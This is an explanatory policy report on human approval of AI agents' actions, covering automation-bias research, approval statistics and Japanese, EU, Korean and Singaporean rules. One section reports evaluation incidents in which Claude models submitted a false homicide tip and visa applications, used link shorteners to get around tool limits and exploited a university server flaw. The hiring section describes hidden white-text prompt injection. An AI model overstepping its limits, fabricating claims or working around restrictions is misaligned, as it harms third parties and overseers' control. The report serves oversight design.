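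A person can check an agent's work without relying on the agent's judgment. An agent that has misread its instructions will probably misread them again when it checks its work. A person may also know something the agent doesn't, as happened at an American child-welfare hotline where an AI scored each report of abuse or neglect for risk and staff decided whether to investigate. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) examined a period when the system malfunctioned and displayed wrong scores. According to Baba, staff tended to dismiss cases wrongly marked as high-risk and still investigated cases that needed it when the score was wrongly low. They could do this because they also had the content of the report and government records.

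These were trained professionals with their own sources of information. The parts maker's office manager, who has ordered steel for years, is in a similar position, but a temporary worker covering for the manager in August is not.

### From AI advice to AI agents

Before agents became common, researchers mostly studied AI that gives advice. A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experimental studies by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with AI usually did better than people alone, but on average did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The combination tended to outperform both when the person was better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Baba attributes the latter result to people not adopting the AI's judgment when it was more accurate than their own.

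This is a warning for approval requests, since a person reviewing a very good agent's work may mostly veto correct actions. But the meta-analysis measured average performance, while companies add approval steps to stop the few mistakes that cost the most. If a reviewer wrongly blocks ten cheap bookings but also stops one payment to a fraudster, the company saves money even though the agent's accuracy falls.

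Studies from 2025 and 2026 add evidence about agents, which do long pieces of work that a person then has to check. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw agents on tasks that could contain a silent defect, a fault that gives no obvious sign. The participants ran tests and inspected the output, but they didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. How often they found defects varied a lot from task to task, while their confidence stayed about the same. A visible failure could make them look more closely, though the effect didn't always last.

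The same thing could easily happen with the purchasing agent. Suppose it confuses two grades of steel with similar names. The office manager checks that the supplier is the usual one, the total adds up and the delivery date is right. All three checks pass because none of them can reveal the mistake, which the manager would have found by comparing the order with the technical drawing.

The study separates how well people think they are overseeing the agent, what they do to oversee it, and whether their oversight works. An approval log records only what they do. It can prove that the office manager opened the order and spent two minutes on it, but a company that takes this as proof of effective review makes the same mistake as the study's participants.

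Experience doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced software developers about how they supervise agents. The developers found it difficult to review agents' code and had adopted shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Seventeen interviews are too few to show how common such shortcuts are, but the shortcuts closely resemble what the participants in the experiment did.

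A detailed record of the agent's work may make people too confident. Brachman and colleagues (2025) studied employees of a technology company who used an agent that chose its own searches. Baba reports that the employees judged the agent's reliability by the number and type of its sources, its log of actions, and the length and style of its answer. None of these guarantees accuracy, and some employees were very confident in wrong answers.

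These studies are small and deal mostly with programming or research, so they don't show what share of wrong bookings or orders an approver would catch. A wrong flight date is much easier to spot than a defect in code, so approval may well work better for airline G's customers than for software developers.

### How often users say yes

The best usage data come from Claude Code, a programming agent made by the American AI company Anthropic. By default, users have to approve each action by hand, as Anthropic explained in a February 2026 study that The Greek Courier republished as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). They can also let the agent approve everything automatically. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, a newsletter article on Anthropic's figures, gives three of them:

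- Users approved 93% of the agent's requests.
- Users with fewer than 50 sessions behind them ran about 20% of their sessions on full automatic approval.
- Among users with about 750 sessions, the share was more than 40%.

The 93% approval rate can't prove that users click "yes" without reading, though many people take it as proof. If 1% of an agent's requests are harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of all requests. A company needs to know how many of the harmful requests its reviewers approved, which the overall approval rate doesn't show. One way to find out is to mix a few deliberately wrong requests in with the real ones each month, with the software set to block them whatever the reviewer answers.

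The growth in automatic approval is more worrying for a company that relies on approval requests. Anthropic describes it as a "steady accumulation of trust" and adds that some users may be setting up the product the way they like it. Both explanations are plausible, but people may also get tired of being asked. The comparison is between newer and more experienced users, so part of the difference may also arise because people who dislike the agent probably don't stay for 750 sessions.

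A safe default setting can be changed later. A software firm may deliver a manufacturer's purchasing agent with approval switched on, but an employee may switch it off a year later to save time. If the manufacturer has decided that orders above ¥100,000 need approval, only one person should be able to change that setting, preferably someone who doesn't have to answer the approval requests.

### Why careful people approve bad requests

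**Automation bias changes how carefully people check.** It can affect even people who don't trust a system blindly. Bach and colleagues (2023) studied eye doctors who used AI to screen patients for damage from diabetes. Baba writes that the doctors spent less time checking an image when the AI had predicted that nothing was wrong. An agent's request has the same effect, because the agent proposes only actions it has already assessed as correct.

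An AI's explanation can make people more likely to accept its mistakes. Schemmer and colleagues (2023) asked people to spot fake hotel reviews with an AI's help. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's correct judgments, but no better at rejecting wrong ones. Kim and colleagues (2025) found that people relied more on a language model's answer when it came with an explanation, whether or not the answer was correct. Links to sources tended to reduce reliance on wrong answers, and when the model was wrong, people did better with sources alone than with sources and an explanation.

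These findings affect what an approval screen should show. If the agent writes "this supplier offers the best value for your needs", the office manager learns only that the agent recommends the supplier it proposed. The last three prices paid for the same steel would be much more useful.

Fatigue can lead people to approve requests even when they distrust the agent. A tired office manager may click "yes" on the 150th request of the day because the other 149 were fine. Training people to be sceptical does little about this. Fewer requests would help, and so would spreading them among several people.

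**Some reviewers lack the time or the facts to judge.** In the maze experiment, the AI sometimes proposed a route that went through a wall. On difficult mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the route was highlighted on the picture, because they could quickly see where it crossed the wall. A written description of the same route took longer to check and gave no significant improvement.

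The evidence that adding a second reviewer prevents mistakes is weak. Lu and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative, and showed them a second opinion next to the AI's. The second opinion made people follow the AI less often, including when the AI was right, so their accuracy didn't improve. They also took longer. A second approver may still be worthwhile for a very large payment, particularly if that person has different information, such as the supplier's telephone number.

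### Two hundred requests a day

If a company's agents make 200 requests a day and 1% of them, or two a day, are harmful, a reviewer who catches 90% of the harmful requests still lets one through every five days on average, while one who catches 50% lets one through every day.

The careful reader and the one who only glances could easily be the same person. Reading each of 200 requests for two minutes takes 6 hours and 40 minutes, most of a working day. Spending ten seconds on each takes about 33 minutes. The assumed catch rates, 90% of mistakes for careful reading and 50% for a quick glance, are both invented.

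Now suppose that a rule sends only the 20 riskiest requests to the reviewer and lets the other 180 through. With 20 requests, the reviewer can spend two minutes on each and catch 90% of the harmful ones among them. The number of mistakes stopped per day is then

*2 × s × 0.9*

where *s* is the share of harmful requests that the rule manages to put among the 20.

| What the reviewer reads | Harmful requests stopped per day | Let through per day | Let through in 240 working days | Reading time per day |
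|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 2 | 480 | None |
| All 200, carefully | 1.8 | 0.2 | 48 | 6 h 40 min |
| All 200, quickly | 1 | 1 | 240 | 33 min |
| The 20 riskiest, if *s* is 80% | 1.44 | 0.56 | 134 | 40 min |
| The 20 riskiest, if *s* is 50% | 0.9 | 1.1 | 264 | 40 min |
| 20 chosen at random | 0.18 | 1.82 | 437 | 40 min |

Sending only the riskiest requests to a person works better than having them look quickly at all 200 if the rule that selects them catches more than about 56% of the harmful ones. It never works better than having the person read all 200 carefully, but few people could keep that up for 240 days.

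Reading all 200 requests carefully also costs more. At ¥1,500 an hour, it costs ¥10,000 a day, compared with ¥1,000 for reading 20. The extra ¥9,000 stops another 0.36 mistakes a day compared with the 80% case, or ¥25,000 per mistake. The company should pay this only if the harmful requests that the rule misses would cost more than ¥25,000 each on average. If the rule ranks requests by the size of the possible loss, most of the losses it misses should be small.

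The shorter list has another advantage. In the 80% case, 1.6 of the 20 requests are harmful, or 8% instead of 1%. The reviewer finds something wrong on most days, and is therefore less likely to conclude that the checking is pointless. The reviewer also wrongly refuses fewer requests. If the reviewer mistakenly refuses 2% of the good requests, a list of 200 leads to four wrong refusals a day, more than twice the number of harmful requests stopped, while a list of 20 leads to about one every three days.

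The calculation has two weaknesses. It counts every harmful request equally, although one may cost ¥3,000 and another ¥3 million. It also assumes that the company knows *s*, which it can learn only by checking some of the 180 requests that went through. Otherwise, a bad rule would look like a good one, because the reviewer never sees the harmful requests that the rule missed.

### The ministries' two remedies

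The ministries say in the main text of Version 1.2 that when people step in to prevent unfair results, it is essential to keep automation bias from influencing their judgment. In a footnote on the bias, they recommend training and having people think through the reasons for themselves before approving anything.

**The evidence on training is mixed.** Baba describes a game by Bansal and colleagues (2019) in which people inspected products for defects and chose in each round whether to rely on an AI. Over time they learned when it failed and stopped relying on it in those cases. They did best when the AI's errors followed a simple and consistent pattern. Such training would help more with an agent that always confuses the same two grades of steel than with one that makes a different mistake each time.

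Training can also backfire. He et al. (2023) gave people a tutorial on logic problems that showed them their own results and the AI's errors. People who had overestimated themselves tended to use the AI better afterwards, but those who had underestimated themselves did significantly worse, because they now wrongly felt superior to the AI and avoided its advice. A company that shows its staff only the agent's worst failures may get the same result, so it should also show them cases where the agent was right and a person would have been wrong.

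**The evidence is stronger for having people think independently.** In an experiment by Li and colleagues (2026), people made their own judgment before seeing the AI's judgment and explanation. They then looked for sensible and odd points in the explanation, went back to their first answer, and wrote down why they were keeping or changing it. Their accuracy rose significantly, and they accepted fewer of the AI's mistakes.

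Under the ministries' wording, an approver could read the agent's reasons, find them convincing and count this as independent thought. It would probably be safer to have the approver commit to a view before seeing those reasons. For example, the purchasing software could ask the office manager how much steel the factory needs this week before it shows the agent's order. If the manager enters half a tonne and the agent's order is for five, the manager doesn't have to be especially alert to notice that at least one of the amounts is wrong.

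These extra steps take time. The eye doctors in Bach's study complained that making their own diagnosis first would cancel out the time saved by the AI. They knew about the bias, but with so many patients they cared more about speed. They preferred a version in which the AI prompted them to look again only if it disagreed with their finding of "nothing wrong", although some felt it was watching them. If the steps add three minutes to each request, 20 requests a day take an extra hour and 200 take an extra ten. The ministries' second remedy is therefore realistic only for a company that has already cut the number of requests, a condition the footnote doesn't mention.

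Neither remedy would have been enough for the participants in *Looks Fine to Me*, who were already checking but had the wrong evidence. The study recommends helping such users recognise when their evidence can't support the conclusion they are about to draw. An approval screen could do this by stating what nobody has checked, for example "the steel grade has not been compared with the drawing". This is more work for the software firm than adding a "yes" button, but users can't do it alone.

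### Actions that never trigger a request

Even a perfect human reviewer can't catch mistakes in decisions the agent doesn't ask about. During a task, agents make many decisions that don't look like actions. An agent given no delivery address may assume last year's, and its later request to approve the order may not mention this. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces AgentMonBench, a test of whether a monitor can find important choices that an agent made during a long task without telling the user, and point to the evidence. These choices include assumptions about incomplete instructions and departures from what the user asked for.

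On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which reports several cases in which its Claude models took unintended actions on real websites and servers. The company described the effects as minimal.

In the best-known case, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, it submitted a tip claiming to remember someone near the scene who matched "the description". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), citing Anthropic's account, reports that the page contained no description of a suspect. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, who learned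 of it only when Anthropic told them in October.

The test ran automatically, and no approval step appears in these accounts of it. Anthropic had relied on written instructions telling the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but the instructions didn't forbid submitting forms. A person who saw the tip before it went out would almost certainly have stopped it, since it takes no specialist knowledge to see that a program can't have witnessed anything.

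But that person would have had to receive an approval request. If Anthropic had required approval only for acts on the same forbidden list, the form would have been submitted without a request, because forms weren't on the list. Requiring approval for every act not explicitly allowed would have caught it, but in a test that visits random websites, this could mean thousands of requests. Blocking all submissions would be simpler.

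In a second case, Fortune reports, a model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped first. The safeguard relied on the model to stop itself. Software that held the forms until a person approved them would probably have prevented this, provided the model had no other way to send them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes what may be the same case. During tests, 20 visa applications went to the US State Department through its public website, one in May and 19 in August. The department hadn't processed any of them when they were discovered. If someone had read the log in May and found the first application, they could have prevented the other 19.

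Approval would have been less useful in some of the other cases. One model used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its tool for fetching web pages. Another exploited a software flaw on a university server, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*. A request to open a short link looks harmless, and most people would not understand a request to run a command on a server. Only a specialist with time to investigate would have had good reason to refuse.

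Anthropic says most of the cases involved what it calls "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. An agent that does this may also try to get around an approval request, which is one more reason for least privilege.

Rijo points out that Anthropic didn't publish the number of incidents or of test runs it had examined, so nobody outside the company can work out how common such behaviour is. Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its new monitoring reliably catches these actions. The new tools blocked every case in the report when Anthropic tried them, which is a good start. But Anthropic already knew what to look for in those cases, and the form on the police website got through because nobody had thought of it.

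## How do other countries' rules on human oversight of agents differ?

The European Union and South Korea have made human oversight of AI a legal duty, but only in sensitive areas such as hiring. Singapore's guidance is voluntary, like Japan's, but covers agents in much more detail. None of these texts requires a person to approve everything an agent does. European and Korean laws on personal data currently come closest to requiring human involvement when an agent rejects job applicants by itself.

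### The European Union: a person who can overrule the system

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. Most of its duties concern *high-risk* systems, and a system's risk level depends mainly on its use. Annex III lists uses in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. An agent that filters job applications is therefore high-risk, while one that books flights normally isn't. Annex I adds AI in products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices.

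Under Article 14, the provider has to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. As far as the risk and the circumstances require, the person in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
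- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, only systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces, need human confirmation before anyone acts on their output. Two trained people normally have to confirm each match separately. Other systems may act first, as long as a person can step in.

This is still more concrete than the "mechanisms that incorporate human judgment" in Minoda's summary of Version 1.2, because a company can test whether its recruiter can reverse a rejection. But being able to reverse it helps little if the recruiter reviews it only after the company has hired someone else.

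Article 26 requires the company that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A junior recruiter who isn't allowed to overrule the agent's ranking wouldn't qualify, however well trained. The company also has to monitor the system, suspend it if a serious risk appears, and keep its logs for at least six months.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026 for Annex III and a year later for Annex I. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. EU lawmakers said they postponed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were running late. They also relaxed a general duty on training, so companies must now take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI rather than ensure that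 it is sufficient.

A system already on the market before its compliance date remains exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. This gives vendors a reason to launch early. However, developers often replace an agent's underlying model, and a new model could change which applicants the agent rejects even if nothing else changes. Vendors would therefore be unwise to assume that the exemption survives a change of model.

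Breaching Article 14 or 26 can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts, and the 2026 regulation extends this to slightly larger companies. A software firm with a turnover of €10 million could be fined at most €300,000. The EU's AI Office can also impose daily penalties on the companies it supervises directly.

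### South Korea: a named person in charge

South Korea's parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the Act took effect in January 2026. Its human oversight requirement therefore applies almost two years before the EU's.

South Korea's Act covers *high-impact* AI, which may seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. The Ministry of Science and ICT's guideline for companies, *고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인*, lists the areas covered, including energy, drinking water, health care, nuclear facilities, transport, hiring, loans and the assessment of school pupils. As in the EU, coverage depends on what the system is used for, so most purchasing and booking agents are not covered.

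Under Article 34, companies that provide high-impact AI, or services based on it, must arrange for people to manage and supervise it. They must also manage risks, prepare explanations, protect users and keep documents. A ministerial notice sets out what supervision involves:

- During development, companies set criteria for when a person intervenes and provide a way to stop or change the system at once, such as an emergency stop.
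- During operation, they check regularly for errors and declining performance, and train people in what the system can do.

Korea's rules become less binding as they become more specific. The Act requires oversight, but under Article 34 the minister can only recommend that companies follow the details in the notice. The guideline that explains the notice has no legal force. A Korean company could therefore argue, as a Japanese one could, that its own form of oversight achieves the same goal.

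The enforcement decree does contain two firm requirements. A company must publish the name and contact details of the person who supervises the AI, for example at its offices or on its website, and it must keep evidence of its measures for five years. The decree also settles whether a company that builds its service on a developer's system can rely on the developer for human oversight, a question Japan has left open. It can't, so each company in the chain needs its own supervisor. The company can rely on what the developer has done about risks, explanations and user protection, unless it changes the system's function significantly.

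Human oversight need not be expensive. The Korean ministry explains that nobody has to watch the system around the clock and that an existing employee can take on the job. That employee needs clear authority and clear criteria for stepping in.

The penalties are mild. The minister can investigate a breach and order the company to correct it, and a company that ignores the order risks a fine of up to ₩30 million (roughly ¥3 million). The government said it would not impose fines for at least the first year. A public order to stop selling its product would harm a large vendor far more than the fine.

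### Singapore: how to ask, and how to check the person who answers

Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI) announced a framework for AI agents at Davos on 22 January 2026, in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The ministry described the framework as guidance to organisations, so a company that ignores it faces no penalty under it. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) used comments from more than 60 companies in the current version, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which it published in May and updated in June.

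IMDA separates two things that the Japanese definition of an agent combines. An agent's *action-space* is what it can do with its tools and permissions, and its *autonomy* is how freely it decides what to do. Nakagawa had asked Japan's review panel for a distinction of this kind. IMDA also describes four levels of human involvement:

1. The agent proposes and a person approves every action.
2. The two work together, and the agent asks at significant steps, such as before it makes a payment.
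3. The agent asks only at critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount.
4. The agent acts and a person observes, perhaps by checking its actions later.

Matsushita complained that an earlier version of Singapore's guidance called for checkpoints without giving concrete criteria for where to put them or how to ask for approval. The current text from Singapore's IMDA partly addresses this. It recommends approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything the user has chosen to approve. One example of unusual behaviour is a delivery route twice as long as the median. But the text sets no general amounts or risk thresholds, so a company still has to set its own limits.

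The advice on the approval request itself is more useful. The request should be short, make the risk clear and leave out long logs. A person may edit a complicated plan before approving it, and may have to write down a reason before deciding on a high-risk action. The software should refuse by default if nobody is available to approve an action or the company has no approval policy for it.

IMDA also wants companies to check the people who approve agents' actions. Companies can measure how often each reviewer rejects or changes an action and how long each answer takes, and look for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from others'. Very few rejections may suggest careless approval but don't prove it, and the same is true of the 93% approval rate in Claude Code. Answer times are a better warning sign, since nobody can read a two-page plan in three seconds.

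Tencent's programming agent CodeBuddy, one of IMDA's case studies, has different approval rules for different actions. It may read files without asking. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a certain command can be permanent for a project. These permissions reduce the number of requests, but the software asks again if a command looks suspicious, even if the user has already allowed that type of command.

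### Security agencies, standards and data protection

On 1 May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services* (US agency CISA, 2026), which the secretariat of Japan's review panel cites. The guide is for organisations that design, develop, deploy or operate agents (A&O Shearman, *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, 2026). It covers agents that rely on large language models (Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services*), whereas Japan's definition can also include other kinds of learning systems.

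The Five Eyes agencies are much more cautious than Japan's ministries. They recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them unrestricted access to sensitive data, according to PAI Platform's *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026). Autokaam's *Five Eyes Guts Agentic Rollouts, Bleeds the Productivity Pitch* quotes their advice that, until standards mature, organisations should expect agents to behave unexpectedly and put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" before efficiency. A company that followed this guidance wouldn't let an agent reject job applicants at all. The guidance is not binding, but it would rule out a product that the binding EU and Korean AI laws allow.

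Matsushita reports that the US standards institute NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to make agents safe, reliable and able to work together. The initiative does not require human oversight. NIST's older AI Risk Management Framework, which is also voluntary, recommends that organisations define and document how people oversee AI and have a way to switch it off. These recommendations can still end up in other countries' rules, since the Korean ministry used the framework as one of its three main references.

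Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, published its guidance on agents on 18 February 2026, two days after Japan's ministries presented their draft. It recommends a "Rule of 2", as A&O Shearman and its co-author Iglesias, in *AEPD Publishes Guidance On Agentic Artificial Intelligence From A Data Protection Perspective*, explain. An agent should never do all three of these things at once:

- process input that the company doesn't control
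- access sensitive information
- act autonomously

The rule is easy to apply because a company only has to answer three yes-or-no questions, without estimating probabilities. It is also crude, because it treats a harmless autonomous action, such as filing a document, like rejecting an applicant. The AEPD's guidance isn't law either, but the agency enforces data protection law in Spain, so a company takes a bigger risk by ignoring its advice than by ignoring Singapore's.

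| | Does it bind? | Systems covered | What a person must be able to do | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, Version 1.2 | No | AI in business, including agents | Judge at points the company chooses | No penalty |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, for hiring from December 2027 | High-risk uses | Understand, override, reverse and stop | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| South Korea, Article 34 | Yes, since January 2026 | High-impact uses | Supervise; the notice adds criteria for stepping in and an emergency stop | Order to correct, then a fine of up to ₩30 million |
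| Singapore | No | Agents built on generative AI | Approve, edit or refuse at checkpoints | No penalty |
| Five-country guide | No | Agents built on language models | Contain the agent and reverse its actions | No penalty |
| NIST initiative | No | Agents | Not yet settled | No penalty |

### An agent that rejects job applicants

Suppose a company receives 1,000 applications for an office job. Its agent reads them, sends 300 to a recruiter and rejects the other 700 by e-mail without a person looking at them.

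**In Japan, the company breaks no rule on AI.** The guidelines' advice on fairness fits this case because a rejection seriously affects the applicant and past hiring data may contain bias. A company that follows the advice would have a person judge the applicants before the rejections go out, or at least offer a human review to applicants who want one. Other Japanese law still applies. For example, employers may not reject women because they are women, whether a manager or an agent rejects them. But Japan's law on personal information gives applicants no general right to refuse an automated decision.

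**The EU already restricts hiring decisions made without human involvement.** Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them significantly. The regulation's preamble cites online recruiting without human intervention as an example. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on contractual necessity or consent must still let the applicant ask for a human review, give their own view and contest the result.

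The company would find it hard to show necessity here. The EU's data protection authorities have accepted in guidelines that a company might need automatic sifting if it gets tens of thousands of applications. At three minutes each, a recruiter could read these 700 in 35 hours, which costs ¥52,500 at ¥1,500 an hour. If 2% of the rejections are wrong and the recruiter catches half of those errors, the company recovers seven suitable applicants for ¥7,500 each, which is cheap compared with another job advertisement.

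The recruiter can't solve the problem by selecting all 700 names and clicking "reject". In a 2023 case about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the company receiving it relies on it heavily. The fine for breaching Article 22 of the GDPR can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, which is more than the maximum for failing to provide human oversight under the AI Act.

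The AI Act will add to these duties from December 2027. The vendor will have to build the agent so that a recruiter can understand, override and stop it. The employer will have to put a competent person in charge and tell applicants that it uses the agent. A rejected applicant will be able to ask for an explanation of the agent's role. The Act alone wouldn't require anyone to read each of the 700 applications before the e-mails go out.

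**In South Korea, an agent may reject a job applicant first, and a person may review the decision later.** The vendor must tell users in advance that its service relies on high-impact AI, publish the name of its supervisor and keep its records. It is less clear whether the employer has the same duties. The Act covers providers of AI products or services, which doesn't obviously include a company filling its own vacancies, but the Korean ministry treats a hiring vendor's customers as operators in one passage of its guideline.

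The ministry's worked example is very close to this case. An invented vendor sells a system that reads applications, conducts interviews and makes the final decision automatically. A person steps in under three conditions:

| Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|
| The system's confidence is below 0.80, for example 0.62 | It displays a warning and the score |
| The system can't find a sentence that supports its result | It withholds the supporting text and alerts the operator |
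| Pass rates for groups, such as men and women, differ by more than a set limit | The company reviews all the results for that group |

The first two responses don't hold back the rejection. A confidence score is also a poor guide to bias. In the example, 65% of the training data comes from men, and a model that has learned to prefer men's career paths might reject women with a confidence of 0.95. The vendor's monthly comparison of groups could reveal this, but only after some applicants had received their rejections.

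The example also contradicts itself. The system makes the final decision, yet the vendor's user guide forbids customers from rejecting anyone solely because of the AI's result. To comply, a customer must have a person consider each rejection. Applicants can also object and get a review by a human expert.

As in the EU, Korea's data law gives individual applicants more protection than its AI law does. Since 2024, the Personal Information Protection Act has allowed people to refuse a fully automated decision that seriously affects their rights, or to ask for an explanation. The right to refuse does not apply in some cases, such as when the person has consented, but the right to an explanation remains.

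Two of the voluntary texts suggest a better design. The agent breaks Spain's Rule of 2 because it meets all three of the rule's conditions. It reads documents written by strangers, handles personal details that may include health or family circumstances, and sends rejections by itself. An applicant could use white text on a white page to hide an instruction telling the agent to rank their application first. The company can't stop strangers from applying, and the agent needs the personal details to compare applications, so the obvious remedy is to have a person confirm the rejections.

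Singapore's case study of X0PA, a recruitment software company, supports the same conclusion. Recruiters and managers make the decisions at shortlisting and final selection, and X0PA trains them to expect mistakes about candidates with unusual careers or little data. But a checkpoint at shortlisting protects rejected applicants only if the recruiter sees them. If the screen shows the best 300 and leaves the other 700 on later pages, the recruiter may approve a sensible shortlist without learning whom the agent left out. The screen should therefore include the proposed rejections, with each applicant's own words beside the agent's reason.

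### What a Japanese company selling abroad has to add

Following Version 1.2 doesn't satisfy either foreign law. The AI Act applies to companies that place AI systems on the EU market, wherever they are based, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It also applies if people in the EU use the output of a system that runs abroad, so a vendor in Osaka can't avoid it by keeping its servers in Japan. Importers, distributors and companies that deploy the system have duties too, as the law firm Cooley notes in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

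From December 2027, the vendor must write technical documentation, assess whether the agent meets the Act's requirements and appoint an EU representative before it sells a new hiring agent in the EU. For hiring systems, it can normally make this assessment itself. Its European customers already need a way to meet their GDPR duties, so they will find it hard to buy from a vendor that offers only an "automatic rejection" mode.

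In South Korea, the vendor has to name a supervisor, prepare the required plans and keep the evidence for five years. A foreign company without a Korean office must also appoint a legal representative there if it exceeds certain thresholds. The Korean ministry gives annual revenue of ₩1 trillion as an example, so most small vendors are exempt from this requirement.

One version of the product could serve all three markets if it holds every rejection until a recruiter has seen the application, lets the recruiter overrule the agent, and logs both the agent's and the recruiter's assessments. The vendor should store the evidence for Korea separately from the applicants' files, because the two have different retention limits. It can keep records of how it supervises the agent for five years, but under the GDPR its customers may not keep rejected applicants' personal details longer than they need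 them.

A company whose agent does less sensitive work has far less to add. Airline G's booking agent would probably fall outside the EU's high-risk list and Korea's high-impact list. The airline would still have to tell customers in both places that they are dealing with AI, but it would remain free to decide when the agent asks them before booking.

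## Will the guidance slow the use of agents in Japan?

The guidance will probably slow agents only a little. It is voluntary, and Japan was behind other countries in using AI before the two ministries gave any advice on human judgment over agents. Laws that require a person, often a licensed one, to do a task are a bigger obstacle, and the government has begun to review them. But neither critics nor supporters of the advice on the review panel estimated how large a burden it imposes, so both sides rely mostly on what seems plausible.

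### Why the government wants agents

The Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan*, dated 14 July 2026, calls the way Japan introduces agentic AI "a matter directly linked to national strength", meaning economic power, defence and technology. It uses "agentic AI" broadly, for AI that plans, acts, checks the result and revises its plan by itself. The AI Promotion Act requires a basic plan for AI. The cabinet adopted the first one in December 2025, and the government rewrote it within seven months, citing the rapid spread of agents.

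The guidance probably won't slow the use of agents much, mainly because Japan is short of workers. According to *ＡＩ政策の現状* (2026), a set of Cabinet Office slides, the working-age population outside Tokyo has shrunk by about a fifth in 30 years, or some 15 million people. The slides cite a Mizuho report, which projects that robots, self-driving vehicles and AI could together cut working hours by 17.2% on average, equivalent to the work of about 12 million people. The projection covers much more than agents. Even if people spent a tenth of the saved time approving what the machines do, hours would still fall by about 15.5%.

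The available figures on uptake cover generative AI in general, so the share of organisations using agents is presumably lower. In medical care, nursing care and welfare, only 8.9% of organisations use generative AI, and in logistics and transport 12.4% do, according to 日本時事新聞's *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示 AI法改正の議論や指標づくりへ作業部会* (2026). The ministries' survey of IT associations found a much higher share using advanced AI, but its respondents were not typical.

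The Basic Plan says that Japan's gap with other growing countries, in both AI use and private investment, had widened by 2025. The advice on agents came later, so it can't have caused this. In *AIの現状と課題* (2025), slides that include personal views, Shoji Watanabe blames slow adoption on unclear benefits, fear of malfunctions and a lack of IT staff in the organisations that would use AI.

Approval requests could reduce the fear of malfunctions. A shop owner who worries about wrong orders may be more willing to try an agent that can't order anything without permission. If so, the guidance would speed up adoption, but nobody has shown this. The Cabinet Office said the AI Promotion Act was needed because Japan lags in developing and using AI and many people are anxious about AI.

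### Too many warnings or too few?

Hayashi told the review panel in February that the list of risks tends to grow as the guidelines become more precise, and that this could restrict companies too much. Hayashi suggested revising the entries on risks that haven't materialised and showing which risks matter most, according to MIC's minutes. This argument is better than a general complaint about red tape, because a long list without priorities gives a cautious legal department a reason to object to almost anything. An employee who proposes an agent has to address every item on the list, even though nobody has to justify leaving things as they are.

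Two other members warned about the risk of not using AI. Sakuma, who presented the work of the AI Governance Association, said executives need to understand risk well enough that vague worry doesn't stop them from using AI. Sakuma also said governance doesn't work if a company leaves it to the departments whose job is to prevent trouble. Ochiai pointed to a discussion paper by Japan's Financial Services Agency, which treats not using AI as a risk because competitors and customers will use it. One example is a bank that looks for fraud by hand while criminals use AI. Ochiai added that the risk differs greatly between industries.

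This is a good reason to use agents, but it doesn't determine how closely a company should supervise them. A bank can use an agent and still have it ask for approval before freezing an account.

Kimura and Kondo argued on behalf of people who never chose to deal with AI. Kimura said that many people use AI without realising it and are affected in ways they didn't intend. Kimura also wanted companies to dispose of data they no longer need, since it could be used for improper profiling. Kondo, who helps older people use digital technology, asked the ministries to write more from the user's point of view because concerns were growing about AI use by older people and minors.

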